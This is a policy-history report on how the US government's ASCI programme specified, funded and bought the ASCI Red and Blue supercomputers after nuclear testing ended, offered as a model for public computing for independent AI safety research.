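# The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative as a model for publicly owned computing for AI safety research

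## ASCI and computing for independent AI safety research

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was a United States government programme that began in 1995 and bought a series of the world's fastest computers so that three national laboratories could assess the condition of nuclear weapons without exploding any. It continues as Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC). The largest artificial intelligence (AI) models take more computing power to train than almost anyone but their developers can afford, and researchers outside those companies who study the models' risks work with far smaller machines. ASCI is relevant to this problem because the government set out to own computing power that did not yet exist, for a purpose that no commercial market served, and got it within the ten years it had allowed.

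### The end of nuclear testing

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The last, named Divider, took place underground in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Less than two weeks later, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that suspended testing for nine months. Members of both parties in Congress wrote the law and Bush signed it very reluctantly, according to von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), though official accounts sometimes credit the halt to him alone. The law allowed up to 15 more tests to fix specific safety or reliability problems, and banned all testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. Few people expected the pause to last, according to Hruby (2022), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary*.

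In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests. She called a meeting of experts instead of signing. Von Hippel, a Princeton professor who attended and doubted the case for the tests, remembers one laboratory director telling her that the laboratories could accept her view if they got as much money for not testing as they had been getting for testing. O'Leary decided that the tests were unnecessary. President Bill Clinton sided with her against his secretaries of defense and state, and White House staff then set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the department's weapons budget. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999, but the moratorium stayed in place. In the autumn of 2025 President Donald Trump ordered weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return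 to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out at the time that the statements that followed did not settle whether he meant explosions.

Losing the tests mattered because nothing else showed a complete weapon working at full scale. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* explains that designers had used computers since the 1940s, but fairly simple calculations were enough because a test would confirm or correct the predictions. After 1992, the same weapons had to stay in service well past their planned lifespan. The government had also stopped developing new designs, and factories could no longer make exact copies of some original parts. An official at one of the laboratories compared the weapons to Ferraris because they were small and hard to manufacture, and some had little room for error. Designers now had to predict how such a weapon would behave after decades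 of radioactive ageing, in three dimensions and from the underlying physics, without a test to check their predictions.

The government responded with science-based stockpile stewardship, a programme for keeping confidence in the weapons through scientific understanding of how they work. *The History of the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI)* (Larzelere, 2009) describes its three parts. The laboratories would build better facilities for experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, inspect ageing weapons more closely, and develop simulations good enough to supply the information that nuclear tests used to give. ASCI was responsible for the simulations.

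ASCI was accelerated because the people who had worked on real nuclear tests were nearing retirement. They had to compare a new simulation's results with the old test records before anyone could trust it, and the laboratories expected most of them to leave within about ten years. Victor Reis, who ran the weapons programme, told scientists and computer makers in September 1994, "We have a 10-year window". ASCI therefore aimed to reach 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second by 2005. Many weapons scientists doubted that simulation could do what was asked of it. Frank Rose, a former deputy head of the agency that now runs the programme, said in Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) that stewardship had let the government vouch for the weapons every year since the late 1990s. Rose was defending a programme he had helped to run, but the long absence of tests supports his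 claim.

### The laboratories and the money

Reis ran Defense Programs, the Department of Energy office responsible for the whole nuclear weapons complex, including the three weapons laboratories. (In 2000 the office became part of a new agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration.) Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the weapons' nuclear components. Sandia, which has sites near both, handles the rest, including firing systems, radars and parachutes. Each year the three laboratory directors tell the president whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

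Los Alamos and Livermore had been rivals since Livermore's founding in 1952, as the government intended. Secrecy kept outside scientists from checking weapons research, so each laboratory checked the other. But ASCI was too large for either to do alone. Reis recruited Gil Weigand, an engineer who had managed supercomputing projects for the Pentagon's research agency. Weigand put the laboratories and headquarters on one committee with one plan, under the slogan "One Program – Three Laboratories".

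Reis also wanted to save the laboratories. In a 2005 interview with Larzelere, he said that this had been his first task and that the test ban gave him the reason for doing it. Given this and the bargain that von Hippel remembers, ASCI was partly a settlement with powerful institutions whose support the president needed. Independent AI researchers have no such leverage, so a proposal modelled on ASCI has to find political support elsewhere.

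ASCI's annual budget grew from $85 million in fiscal 1996, when the president had asked for $45 million, to $747 million by 2001. Over its first decade the programme spent more than $5.2 billion. GAO's 1999 audit for Congress, *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative*, gives the same total as a forecast for fiscal years 1996 to 2004. About 15% of ASCI's funding, or roughly $780 million, bought computers. More than 80% supported people: the physicists and programmers who wrote the simulations, and the specialists who made new machines usable. If public AI computing had the same proportions, a budget that counted only hardware would leave out about 85% of the cost. Larzelere helped to lead ASCI in its early days, and Livermore commissioned his history, so his praise for the programme needs more caution than his figures do.

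### What a supercomputer is

The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) defines a supercomputer, roughly, as a machine that comes close to the best performance currently achievable on demanding calculations. The speed needed to qualify therefore rises as computers improve. In 1994 the US government, which restricted exports of supercomputers, raised its threshold almost eightfold in a single amendment. Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second; a teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, which is the limit of the hardware. Real programs run at a lower sustained speed because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. The best-known ranking of supercomputers uses Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations.

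Until the 1980s the fastest computers had one very powerful processor, or a handful, attached to a common memory. That design was nearing its limits just as the personal computer was making small processors cheap, so engineers began to link hundreds and then thousands of these processors and divide each calculation among them. Some problems are easy to divide. A search for patterns in recorded data, for example, splits into independent pieces that volunteers' home computers can work through over the internet. Simulating a weapon's explosion is harder to divide, because a processor that follows one small region needs results from the neighboring regions at every step and sits idle until they arrive. The network between the processors therefore matters as much as the processors do, and the same number of chips scattered across a country would be no substitute. Training a large AI model is the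 same type of problem, since thousands of chips adjust one model together and have to keep exchanging results.

Buyers also distinguish between capability and capacity. Capability computing uses most of a machine to finish one very large job as soon as possible. Capacity computing runs many smaller jobs at once, and the buyer wants the most work per dollar. A capability machine can usually be split up to do capacity work, but at a higher price than the work requires. A capacity system often can't handle a capability job. The National Research Council observes that the volunteers' home computers, which beat any single supercomputer at their own task, would do very badly at a weather simulation. In AI, one large training run is a capability job, while putting a finished model through thousands of short tests is capacity work. A public buyer can easily pay for the wrong machine without first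 deciding whether safety researchers need capability or capacity.

### Independent safety researchers and their computers

Independent safety researchers study the risks and reliability of AI models, and neither work for nor take direction from a company that develops them. Much of their work is testing a model with tasks that reveal what it can do and how it misbehaves, such as whether it will help with a dangerous request or deceive its user. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers that change inside a model as it runs to work out how it arrives at an answer. Others train or retrain models under controlled conditions to find out what causes a fault or whether a proposed remedy removes it.

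All of this takes computing power, which is scarce outside the companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at a time, and that 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. The survey covered academic AI research in general, so it is only a rough guide to safety researchers, some of whom work at better-funded institutes. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about three and a half times a year since 2020. Nobody outside the companies can afford to repeat a developer's training run to see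 whether a particular technical decision made the model safer or more dangerous.

The gap also changes over time, because the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, a public machine that matched the largest training runs on the day it opened would supply about a sixteenth of what the largest runs used twenty months later. ASCI also planned for rapid growth, but its goal of multiplying Livermore's computing power more than 7,000 times in a decade meant doubling it about every nine months.

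Companies employ their own safety researchers, who have better access to models and machines than outsiders do, but there are two arguments for giving outsiders access as well. The first is that safety research has to compete for chips inside the companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a chip assigned to safety research neither serves customers nor helps to build the next model. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It is harder to establish how much computing companies actually devote to safety, and the 5% share in Gan's model is an assumption. The second argument is independence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that nobody is owed unlimited computing, but that public-interest researchers should be able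 to test claims and identify risks without depending on the firms they are evaluating. This argument would hold even if every company safety team did excellent work.

More computing would not by itself give independent researchers access to the leading models. Interpretability research and retraining require a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and developers of closed models do not share them. These developers also have internal models more capable than any they sell. With a large public machine, outside researchers could train their own models and study those whose weights anyone can download. Deeper work on a closed model would still need the developer's agreement, perhaps through structured access, which allows controlled use beyond what the public product offers without handing over the weights. The weapons laboratories never had this problem because they had designed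 the weapons and held the test records.

### Public money, public ownership and one mission

Applying the ASCI method to AI safety research requires working out which parts carry over to users who are independent of one another and of the government, and who intend to publish their findings. ASCI closely combined public money, public ownership and a single urgent mission, but a computing program can have some of these without the others.

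A government could give researchers grants to rent time from cloud companies, which is quick and spares it from running a machine. But the suppliers would decide what hardware to offer and on what terms, and several of the largest are AI developers or closely tied to one, so researchers would still have the dependence that the grants were meant to end. Because the weapons laboratories owned their machines, they could keep them in their own buildings, run secret programs on them, and decide which jobs came first. But ownership does not settle who should come first when hundreds of unconnected research groups want the same machine.

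The mission is the hardest of the three to reproduce. The National Research Council compared supercomputers with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose great cost astronomers justified with care, though they probably gave much less attention to securing the supercomputers their field also relies on. Supercomputers are useful to so many fields that no single field campaigns for one. ASCI avoided this problem because one field did. Its managers could judge every proposal by whether it helped maintain the nuclear stockpile, and the president needed the laboratories to report on the stockpile every year. The moratorium on nuclear testing meant they needed computers to do so.

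Independent researchers choose their own questions, often disagree about which risks matter, and have no single official waiting for their results. They have one advantage over the weapons scientists, which is that any critic with enough computing power can check published AI research by repeating it. The law kept outsiders from checking weapons research, so two rival laboratories had to check each other's work.

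## ASCI Red: setting a target and buying the first machine

The government needed to know how fast a computer ASCI required before it could buy one. In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, picked one calculation that the weapons laboratories badly needed to run and worked out how fast a computer would have to be to run it.

### The 1994 calculation

They chose boosting in a weapon's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of a thermonuclear weapon. Boosting increases the primary's yield by fusing a little hydrogen gas inside it. Larzelere reprints their calculation, except for the resolution they assumed, which is classified.

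A Cray YMP, a leading supercomputer of the time, needed 500 hours to simulate boost in two dimensions. But experiments had shown that boost is a three-dimensional process, and the effects of ageing or altered parts would show up only in three dimensions. Adding the third dimension multiplied the work by 1,000, to 500,000 hours, much as if the scientists had to repeat the two-dimensional calculation for a thousand slices through the weapon.

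The existing programs also relied on empirical factors from tests of existing weapons. These were less reliable for a weapon that had aged or changed, so programmers would have to replace them with better physics. Christensen and McMillan estimated that this would multiply the computing required by about 100, bringing the total to 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years, on one Cray.

They then considered how long a weapons analyst could wait. They settled on 100 hours, about four days, because the analyst would still remember what the run was for and could repeat it often enough to solve a problem. Doing 50 million hours of work in 100 hours would take the equivalent of 500,000 Crays, each with a peak speed of 333 million operations a second (333 megaFLOP/s):

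500 hours × 1,000 × 100 ÷ 100 hours × 333 megaFLOP/s ≈ 167 teraFLOP/s

Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the result independently. ASCI's managers set the goal at 100 teraFLOP/s because they expected programmers to find more efficient methods. Even if they found none, a 100-teraFLOP/s machine would finish the run in about a week instead of four days. Christensen and McMillan also gave a scientific reason for aiming at roughly this speed. When a coarse simulation produced a strange result, scientists could not tell whether it came from errors in solving the equations or from physics that nobody had understood. They predicted that 100 teraFLOP/s would allow enough detail to distinguish the two.

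The factor of 100 for better physics was the least certain number, since it was for programs that nobody had written. A factor of 30 would have lowered the estimate to 50 teraFLOP/s, and a factor of 300 would have raised it to 500. Christensen and McMillan expected research to raise the estimate in some ways and lower it in others, and hoped that the changes would cancel out. The laboratory directors gave Congress very different figures in 1996. C. Paul Robinson of Sandia asked for a further hundredfold to thousandfold improvement in hardware and software combined, while Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos said ten-thousandfold. Hecker also testified that the necessary three-dimensional calculations would take 100 years on existing machines. This roughly agrees with the Livermore estimate of 50 million Cray hours, which would have taken about 139 years on Livermore's fastest computer.

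A less obvious weakness is that the calculation used the Cray's peak speed, so it holds only if weapons programs reach the same share of peak speed on the new machine as on the old one. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists who advise the government, later reported in *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) that weapons programs on ASCI's computers ran at between 0.5% and 15% of peak speed, depending on the method, and that many commercial and scientific programs did no better. JASON also expected the most demanding weapons jobs to need 1,000 teraFLOP/s within ten years, and more after that.

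The 100 teraFLOP/s target would eventually be too low, but it was useful because anyone who doubted it could see which assumption to dispute. A public buyer could size a machine for AI safety research in the same way, by choosing an important experiment and deciding how long researchers can wait for the result.

### Ten years and the growth curve

The calculation gave a target speed but no deadline. Nobody knew how quickly the weapons would deteriorate, so ASCI based its deadline on when the scientists would retire, which was easier to predict. The last large group who could check a simulation against the old tests would begin to leave in about 2005. Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) reported that Gil Weigand, who ran ASCI, said the designers were ageing along with the weapons. By then the deadline was a year earlier. Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS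 by 2004* (1998) reported that President Clinton promised 100 teraFLOP/s by 2004 in a speech at Los Alamos in February 1998.

A graph in a 1995 draft of the programme's plan compared ASCI's planned growth with a "Status Quo" line based on Moore's Law. The staff came to call the graph "the Curve". In its most familiar form, Moore's Law holds that computing performance at a given cost doubles about every 18 months, which multiplies it by about 100 in ten years. Livermore needed more than 7,000 times its existing computing power, which would take about 19 years at that rate. Mattson and Henry, two Intel engineers, accepted in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* that industry would eventually build a 100-teraFLOP/s machine by itself, but explained that the Department of Energy was paying to get one sooner.

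The slide *ASCI “Compute” requirements* lists the planned steps as 3 teraFLOP/s by 1998, 10 by 2000, 30 by 2001 and 100 by 2004. The 7,000-fold figure overstates how far these steps departed from Moore's Law, because it starts from Livermore's best computer, which had a speed of 13.7 gigaFLOP/s (billion operations a second) when a Fujitsu machine in Japan had already reached 170 on the Linpack test. Once ASCI had a one-teraFLOP/s machine, at the end of 1996, the plan required a hundredfold increase in about eight years, compared with about fortyfold under Moore's Law. Much of the acceleration therefore came from the first purchase.

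Record speeds had also been rising faster than Moore's Law before ASCI began. The first four columns below come from Mattson and Henry's list of Linpack records, and the last is the speed divided by the number of processors.

| Year | Machine | Processors | GigaFLOP/s | MegaFLOP/s per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Intel iPSC/860 | 128 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 1991 | Intel Delta | 512 | 13.9 | 27 |
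| 1992 | Thinking Machines CM-5 | 1,024 | 59.7 | 58 |
| 1993 | Intel Paragon | 3,744 | 143 | 38 |
| 1994 | Intel Paragon | 6,768 | 281 | 42 |
| 1996 | Hitachi CP-PACS | 2,048 | 368 | 180 |
| 1996 | ASCI Red, partly built | 7,264 | 1,060 | 146 |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | 9,152 | 1,340 | 146 |

From 1990 to 1994 the computing speed record doubled about every seven months, mainly because engineers used far more processors. At that pace it would have passed one teraFLOP/s early in 1996. ASCI Red reached that speed in December with only slightly more processors than the 1994 machine, because each one did about three and a half times as much work. The government had also set the goal before ASCI existed. NITRD's *HPCC Program Successes* (1994), a progress report on federal computing research, lists sustained teraFLOP/s systems as a goal for 1996. ASCI added a customer that urgently needed such a machine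 and had the money to buy one.

A later slide, *U.S. National Security Community Needs to Address Major Speed Bump Ahead*, warned that ASCI could not keep its computers four times as powerful as those at other sites. Going further would cost too much and need too much electricity and floor space, and the software would not keep up.

### The decision of January 1995

Larzelere's history, which Livermore commissioned, is the main source for how ASCI bought its first machine. In 2005, ten years after the events, he interviewed many of the people involved. Their memories of conversations are therefore less certain than the dates of the contract and the speed records, which Intel and the government published at the time.

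On 5 January 1995 the three laboratories' heads of computing met Weigand at Bishop's Lodge, a hotel outside Santa Fe. He asked each to propose the first ASCI computer. He expected Los Alamos and Livermore to stay close to the Cray designs they knew, with a modest amount of parallel computing. Ed Barsis of Sandia wanted a massively parallel machine made of thousands of ordinary processors, each with its own memory. He said it would exceed one teraFLOP/s on Linpack before the end of 1996.

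Weigand chose Sandia. The other two laboratories had expected to get the first machine, and could argue with good reason that the test ban had hurt them most, because Sandia could check most of its non-nuclear parts without a nuclear explosion. That evening Weigand telephoned Victor Reis, the head of the weapons programme, to warn him that the other laboratories' directors would probably call. Reis asked whether it was the right thing to do, and accepted the decision when Weigand said yes.

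Sandia had been working on parallel computing for years. In 1988 it won a prize for running three engineering calculations about a thousand times faster with 1,024 processors. Most computer scientists had believed that even thousands of processors could not speed up a calculation by more than 50 to 100 times, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*. In December 1994 scientists from Sandia, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Intel set the 281-gigaFLOP/s record on a Paragon. Larzelere omits this record when he compares the teraFLOP/s goal with the fastest computers of January 1995, which makes Barsis's promise look bolder than it was. Still, few people had much faith in parallel computing, even inside Sandia. Grant Heffelfinger, a retired Sandia director, says in Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s heritage in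 Advanced Simulation and Computing* that Barsis "took a huge risk on parallel computing".

Weigand intended the machine for all three laboratories, not just Sandia, and the "ASCI" in its name was meant to show this. The laboratories jointly wrote the paper justifying the purchase and judged the bids together with headquarters. Sharing the finished machines was harder. By 1997 the managers realised they had underestimated how much help distant users would need, and they added a new part to the programme to provide it.

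In 2003 Schwitters and colleagues found that each laboratory normally had a reserved section of ASCI's largest computers. This was fair, but as a result, machines built for the largest jobs spent much of their time on smaller ones. Schwitters and colleagues recommended that the laboratories review proposals for the most powerful machines together, as physicists do for time on particle accelerators. Independent AI researchers would face the same problem on a larger scale, because if hundreds of groups each had a guaranteed share of a machine, little of it would be left for a large training run.

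### Money, bids and the contract

Weigand had picked a computer that did not yet exist, and ASCI had no money to pay for it. Congress did not pass the programme's first budget until November 1995. To start the purchase, headquarters used $15 million from a technology-transfer fund, which paid the laboratories to develop technologies that would help American companies compete. Each project the fund supported had to benefit both the weapons programme and industry. ASCI's managers persuaded the department's finance staff that paying a company to develop a teraFLOP/s computer would meet this requirement.

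The laboratories issued a request for proposals on 4 April, three months after the meeting, and gave companies 30 days to respond. Headquarters and the three laboratories evaluated the bids in the week of 15 May, held discussions with the bidders on 8 and 9 June, and then selected Intel. Cray Research, IBM and nCube had also submitted proposals, according to Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995), which described Sandia as "a long-time Intel shop". The short deadline probably favoured a supplier that already knew the customer and had a similar machine on the market. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the contract on 7 September 1995.

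Sources differ on the price. Route Fifty reported $46 million, as did Microprocessor Report's *The Death of the Superprocessor* the following month. By December 1996 the figure was $55 million, yet the Department of Energy's *DOE's "Ultra" Computer Reaches 1 Trillion Operations Per Second Milestone* (1996) declared the machine "On Time and On Budget". Schwitters and colleagues list payments of $18 million, $24 million, $6 million and $8 million for fiscal years 1996 to 1999, a total of $56 million. That list may not include the $15 million that headquarters found earlier. None of these accounts explains the $9 million difference between the $46 million and $55 million figures.

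Since Intel had no such computer in its catalogue, the contract was partly for research and development. Barsis recalled in 2005 that Sandia had written in a requirement for Intel to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specification. Intel therefore carried much of the risk that thousands of processors would work together less well than it had promised. This protected Sandia only if the specification measured what it needed, because a supplier can satisfy a contract based on Linpack with a computer that runs the buyer's own programs badly.

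The IT History Society describes two original goals for ASCI Red: a true teraFLOP/s machine by the end of 1996, and an ASCI application using all of the machine's processors and memory by September 1997. Intel met both. The second result showed that a real program could use the whole computer, but not that it would run efficiently. A contract for a public AI machine could require a minimum speed on a completed training run of the kind that safety researchers need.

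### Building the machine

Red had 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, a chip Intel sold for desktop computers and servers. Each could do at most 200 million operations a second, for a total peak of about 1.8 teraFLOP/s. The machine filled 85 cabinets and about 1,600 square feet of floor. In Intel's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996), a company vice president said that using commercial products let the government benefit from research the wider market had already paid for. This was true of the processors and memory, but the network connecting them relied on two custom Intel chips. Most processors ran a very small operating system from Sandia and the University of New Mexico, which left more memory and processing time for the simulations.

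Red also had to switch between secret and open work. Department of Energy rules barred anyone from ever connecting a disk that had held classified data to an outside network. Intel therefore built two separate disk systems, one at each end of the computer, and cabinets where operators could disconnect either end by unplugging cables. In its announcement, the department promised civilian research on subjects such as cancer, AIDS and severe weather. The design made this physically possible, but the uses Larzelere describes are mostly weapons work. A public AI machine that handled a company's unpublished model weights alongside open research would need a similar separation.

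Intel's engineers tested the computer as they built it. On 17 October 1996 they reached 208 gigaFLOP/s with 11 cabinets. The Hitachi machine had already reached 368 gigaFLOP/s, although Larzelere writes that the October result made Intel's computer the world's most powerful. The engineers reached 327 gigaFLOP/s on 22 November and passed one teraFLOP/s on 4 December at Intel's plant in Oregon, with about three-quarters of the processors installed. A week later they repeated the demonstration for government officials, who announced the record on 16 December.

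Intel then moved the machine to New Mexico in sections. Before the rest arrived, Sandia's programmers were already testing their software on five cabinets in a secure area. By 12 June 1997, about 29 months after the meeting at Bishop's Lodge, Red was in service at Sandia, where it reached 1.338 teraFLOP/s on Linpack.

### The sceptics and the outcome

Many computer scientists had thought nobody would reach one teraFLOP/s before 2000. When O'Leary announced the contract, Norris Parker Smith of the trade publication HPCWire wrote a parody in which the machine ended up abandoned in a dusty museum. One university computer scientist agreed with Smith in an email, and expected a teraFLOP/s by 1999 from a machine made entirely of small computers whose processors shared a common memory. Both men were wrong about the date and which design would reach one teraFLOP/s first.

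A more serious objection, which Route Fifty raised in 1995, was that many of Red's 9,000 processors would sit idle without highly customised software, and that nearly all programs might run far below a teraFLOP/s. The evidence largely supports this. Red reached about 74% of its peak speed on Linpack, but at the efficiencies that Schwitters and colleagues later found for weapons programs, a machine of its size would deliver between 9 and 270 gigaFLOP/s.

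Red still let scientists run simulations that had been impossible before. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* describes a simulation of a weapon's fuze (the device that triggers it) as the weapon hits its target. The model had 100 million cells, more than any earlier computer could hold in memory, so the scientists needed Red's memory as much as its speed. Certain parts had to survive for a fraction of a millisecond after impact to do their job before the shock destroyed them, and the scientists could now follow the whole sequence in one calculation.

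The sceptics also expected constant breakdowns. If each of 9,216 processors failed once in 30 years, one would fail about every 28 hours, and Red had thousands of other parts. During design, engineers predicted an average of 27 hours between hardware interruptions. The actual average was several hundred hours, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. Technicians could replace most failed parts while the computer was running, and a failure stopped only the job that was using the part.

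Red was at the top of the TOP500, the main ranking of supercomputers, from June 1997 to June 2000, partly because of an upgrade in 1999. Sandia had asked for a larger network than the first processors needed so that it could install faster processors later. The new chips ran at 333 megahertz instead of 200 and raised peak speed to about 3.15 teraFLOP/s. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* dates Red's retirement to September 2005. Red was still among the world's 500 fastest computers then, but newer machines did more work for the space, electricity and cooling they needed.

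Los Alamos and Livermore had thought Barsis's design would work but rightly doubted that enough customers would buy it, so they preferred a rival design that linked clusters of commercial machines. The trade publication Tech Monitor had already reported doubts about Intel's supercomputer division, which depended heavily on government research money in a market that had stopped growing. While Intel was still building Red, Tech Monitor reported that the company would stop taking orders for the Paragon and sell smaller versions of Red only through other companies.

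Larzelere writes that Intel left the supercomputer business the year after Red's success because it did not want to compete with the computer makers who bought its chips. TOP500 says Intel closed its supercomputer division before Red's launch. Either way, the government had paid for a new type of computer and then lost the company that knew how to build it. The contract could only make Intel finish Red, not design a successor. A public AI programme would run the same risk if it relied on a supplier that earned most of its money elsewhere.

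Several years later, Sandia ordered a successor, Red Storm, from Cray. The contract required Cray to sell the design to other customers as well, as a Sandia official explained in Data Center Dynamics' *After the storm*. According to Sandia Lab News, 124 later machines descended from Red Storm.

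## ASCI Blue: two suppliers, staged delivery and critical audits

Other companies besides Intel gave up on supercomputers in the 1990s. Nine computer makers attended the September 1994 workshop at which Victor Reis described ASCI's ten-year window and warned that unless someone acted, "the nation will be out of the supercomputing business". Within a year, according to Larzelere, four of the nine had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer business. ASCI planned to buy a series of ever faster computers, so it needed companies that would last long enough to build them.

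### Machines that companies could sell elsewhere

Supercomputer makers had depended too heavily on the government. It was their best-paying customer and wanted much more speed than businesses did, so they designed computers that few businesses wanted. When the Cold War ended, defence orders shrank and other customers did not make up the difference. Parallel computers were also hard to sell because customers had to rewrite their programs at great expense before they could use them. Thinking Machines, Kendall Square and MasPar went bankrupt or came under new owners. Cray Research, which had supplied most of the weapons laboratories' supercomputers in the 1980s, became part of Silicon Graphics (SGI) in February 1996.

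Reis and Gil Weigand therefore wanted the next machines to use technology that the makers could also sell to others. The design came out of a meeting at Livermore on 9 March 1995. Ed Barsis of Sandia wrote out in red marker the massively parallel design that became ASCI Red. Bill McCurdy of Livermore then sketched in blue marker a cluster of smaller computers, each with several processors sharing one memory, joined by a network so that they could all work on one problem. A maker could sell these computers singly to ordinary customers, while the laboratories bought dozens or hundreds to connect in a cluster. Ordinary sales would then pay for much of the engineering and give the maker its own reason to design a successor.

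Nobody at the meeting knew which design would work at a teraFLOP/s, so the laboratories decided to build both. The budget Reis had seen the month before covered only one, and Weigand took on the job of finding the rest of the money.

Unlike ASCI, a government buying AI computers today would not need to keep its suppliers in business, because companies already buy AI chips in enormous numbers. But it would also be a small customer, with much less influence than ASCI had over what the suppliers design.

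### Requirements, targets and stages

Defense Programs and the laboratories asked companies for ideas on 14 August 1995 and issued the request for proposals on 20 February 1996. They wanted a computer with a nominal speed of 3 teraFLOP/s. Bids were due on 26 March, but the laboratories extended the deadline because SGI and Cray, which might have bid separately, needed time to write a joint proposal after their merger.

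The request combined mandatory requirements with targets. A bidder could miss one target if the technology or the cost made it impractical, and the evaluators would judge each bid against the targets as a whole. ASCI's machines usually took three or four years to become fully operational, so bidders had to promise performance from processors and networks that nobody had yet designed. A rigid specification would have forced them either to promise too little or to guess.

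The supplier would deliver the computer in stages. The initial system had to prove the design and give programmers something to work on immediately. The final system, which the laboratories called Sustained Stewardship TeraFLOP/s, would follow two years later. In between, a "technology refresh" would update the initial system so that programmers would not be preparing for the final system on obsolete hardware. Staged delivery also let the laboratories find problems while they could still change the plan.

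The final system had to sustain one teraFLOP/s on a hydrodynamics program, which calculates how materials flow. The laboratories chose this test because it was closer than Linpack to the programs that Livermore and Los Alamos ran. It was also much harder than Linpack. The machine's theoretical peak was 3 teraFLOP/s, so it would have to reach a third of that speed on realistic physics.

### Two winners and one budget

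The evaluators met at Los Alamos in May 1996 and quickly settled on two bids. IBM proposed to expand the SP-2, a computer it already sold. In the first machine each processor would have its own memory, in the refresh groups of four would share memory, and the final system would have groups of eight and a new network. SGI made a more ambitious proposal, to start with a cluster of its 32-processor Origin2000 computers and finish with 4,096 processors sharing one memory. Any processor could then read any data directly, and programmers would no longer have to write instructions for sending it between parts of the machine. The evaluators liked the idea but wondered whether it was too ambitious, and whether SGI, which had just merged with another company, could carry it out.

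ASCI had money for one machine, but on the laboratories' recommendation, Reis and Weigand bought two and revised the budget. IBM's went to Livermore as Blue Pacific, and SGI's went to Los Alamos as Blue Mountain. One reason for buying both was that the two suppliers were unlikely to fail in the same way. The other was that both laboratories had programmers who needed a large machine, and networks were not yet secure enough for scientists at one laboratory to work productively on a computer at the other.

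Nextgov's *IBM snares $93M ASCI pact for machine at Livermore* reported IBM's contract in July 1996, while SGI was still negotiating. SGI's contract followed in the autumn and required an initial system of 256 processors at Los Alamos within 90 days, according to Nextgov's *Cray eyes new DOE performance levels* (1996). SGI planned to deliver half of the processors within 30 days and the rest by the end of the year. The final system, with 3,072 processors, was due in December 1998.

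The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reported in *Information Technology* (1998) that Blue Pacific cost about $95 million and Blue Mountain about $135 million. A teraFLOP/s of peak speed therefore cost about $30 million on Blue Pacific, about the same as on Red, and more than $40 million on Blue Mountain. The comparison is rough because the Blue Pacific figure includes development and some support. Still, designing for the commercial market does not seem to have made these computers cheaper than Red, for which Intel had developed a special network.

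### What IBM and SGI delivered

IBM's first components ran at 136 gigaFLOP/s, according to the Department of Energy. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ASCI Computing Systems Roadmap* lists demonstrations of IBM's final system in September 1998 and SGI's in November. Both machines were fully in place by early 1999, close to the original date, but they differed from the machines the suppliers had bid.

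SGI made the larger change. It cancelled the processor it had planned to use, and Blue Mountain ended up with 6,144 processors, twice the number in the contract. The peak speed was about the same, so each processor was roughly half as fast as the contract had assumed. SGI also gave up the single shared memory. Blue Mountain was 48 separate computers with 128 processors each, and programmers had to manage the traffic between them after all. IBM kept four processors on each shared memory instead of moving to eight. The speeds below are in teraFLOP/s. The peaks are the planned figures from GAO's 1998 audit, and the Linpack results for November 1999 are from Larzelere.

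| | Blue Pacific | Blue Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and laboratory | IBM, Livermore | SGI, Los Alamos |
| Final system in the bid | 8 processors per shared memory | 4,096 processors on one shared memory |
| Final system delivered | 5,856 processors, 4 per shared memory | 6,144 processors, 128 per shared memory |
| Peak speed | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Linpack speed | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Linpack as a share of peak | 66% | 52% |

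Larzelere also writes that both systems "peaked at more than 3 teraFLOP/s on the Linpack benchmark". His own ranking figures show this is wrong, and he seems to have confused the hardware's theoretical peak with a measured result. The difference matters because Red, an older machine with a similar peak speed, was still faster on Linpack than either Blue, reaching 2.3 teraFLOP/s after its 1999 upgrade.

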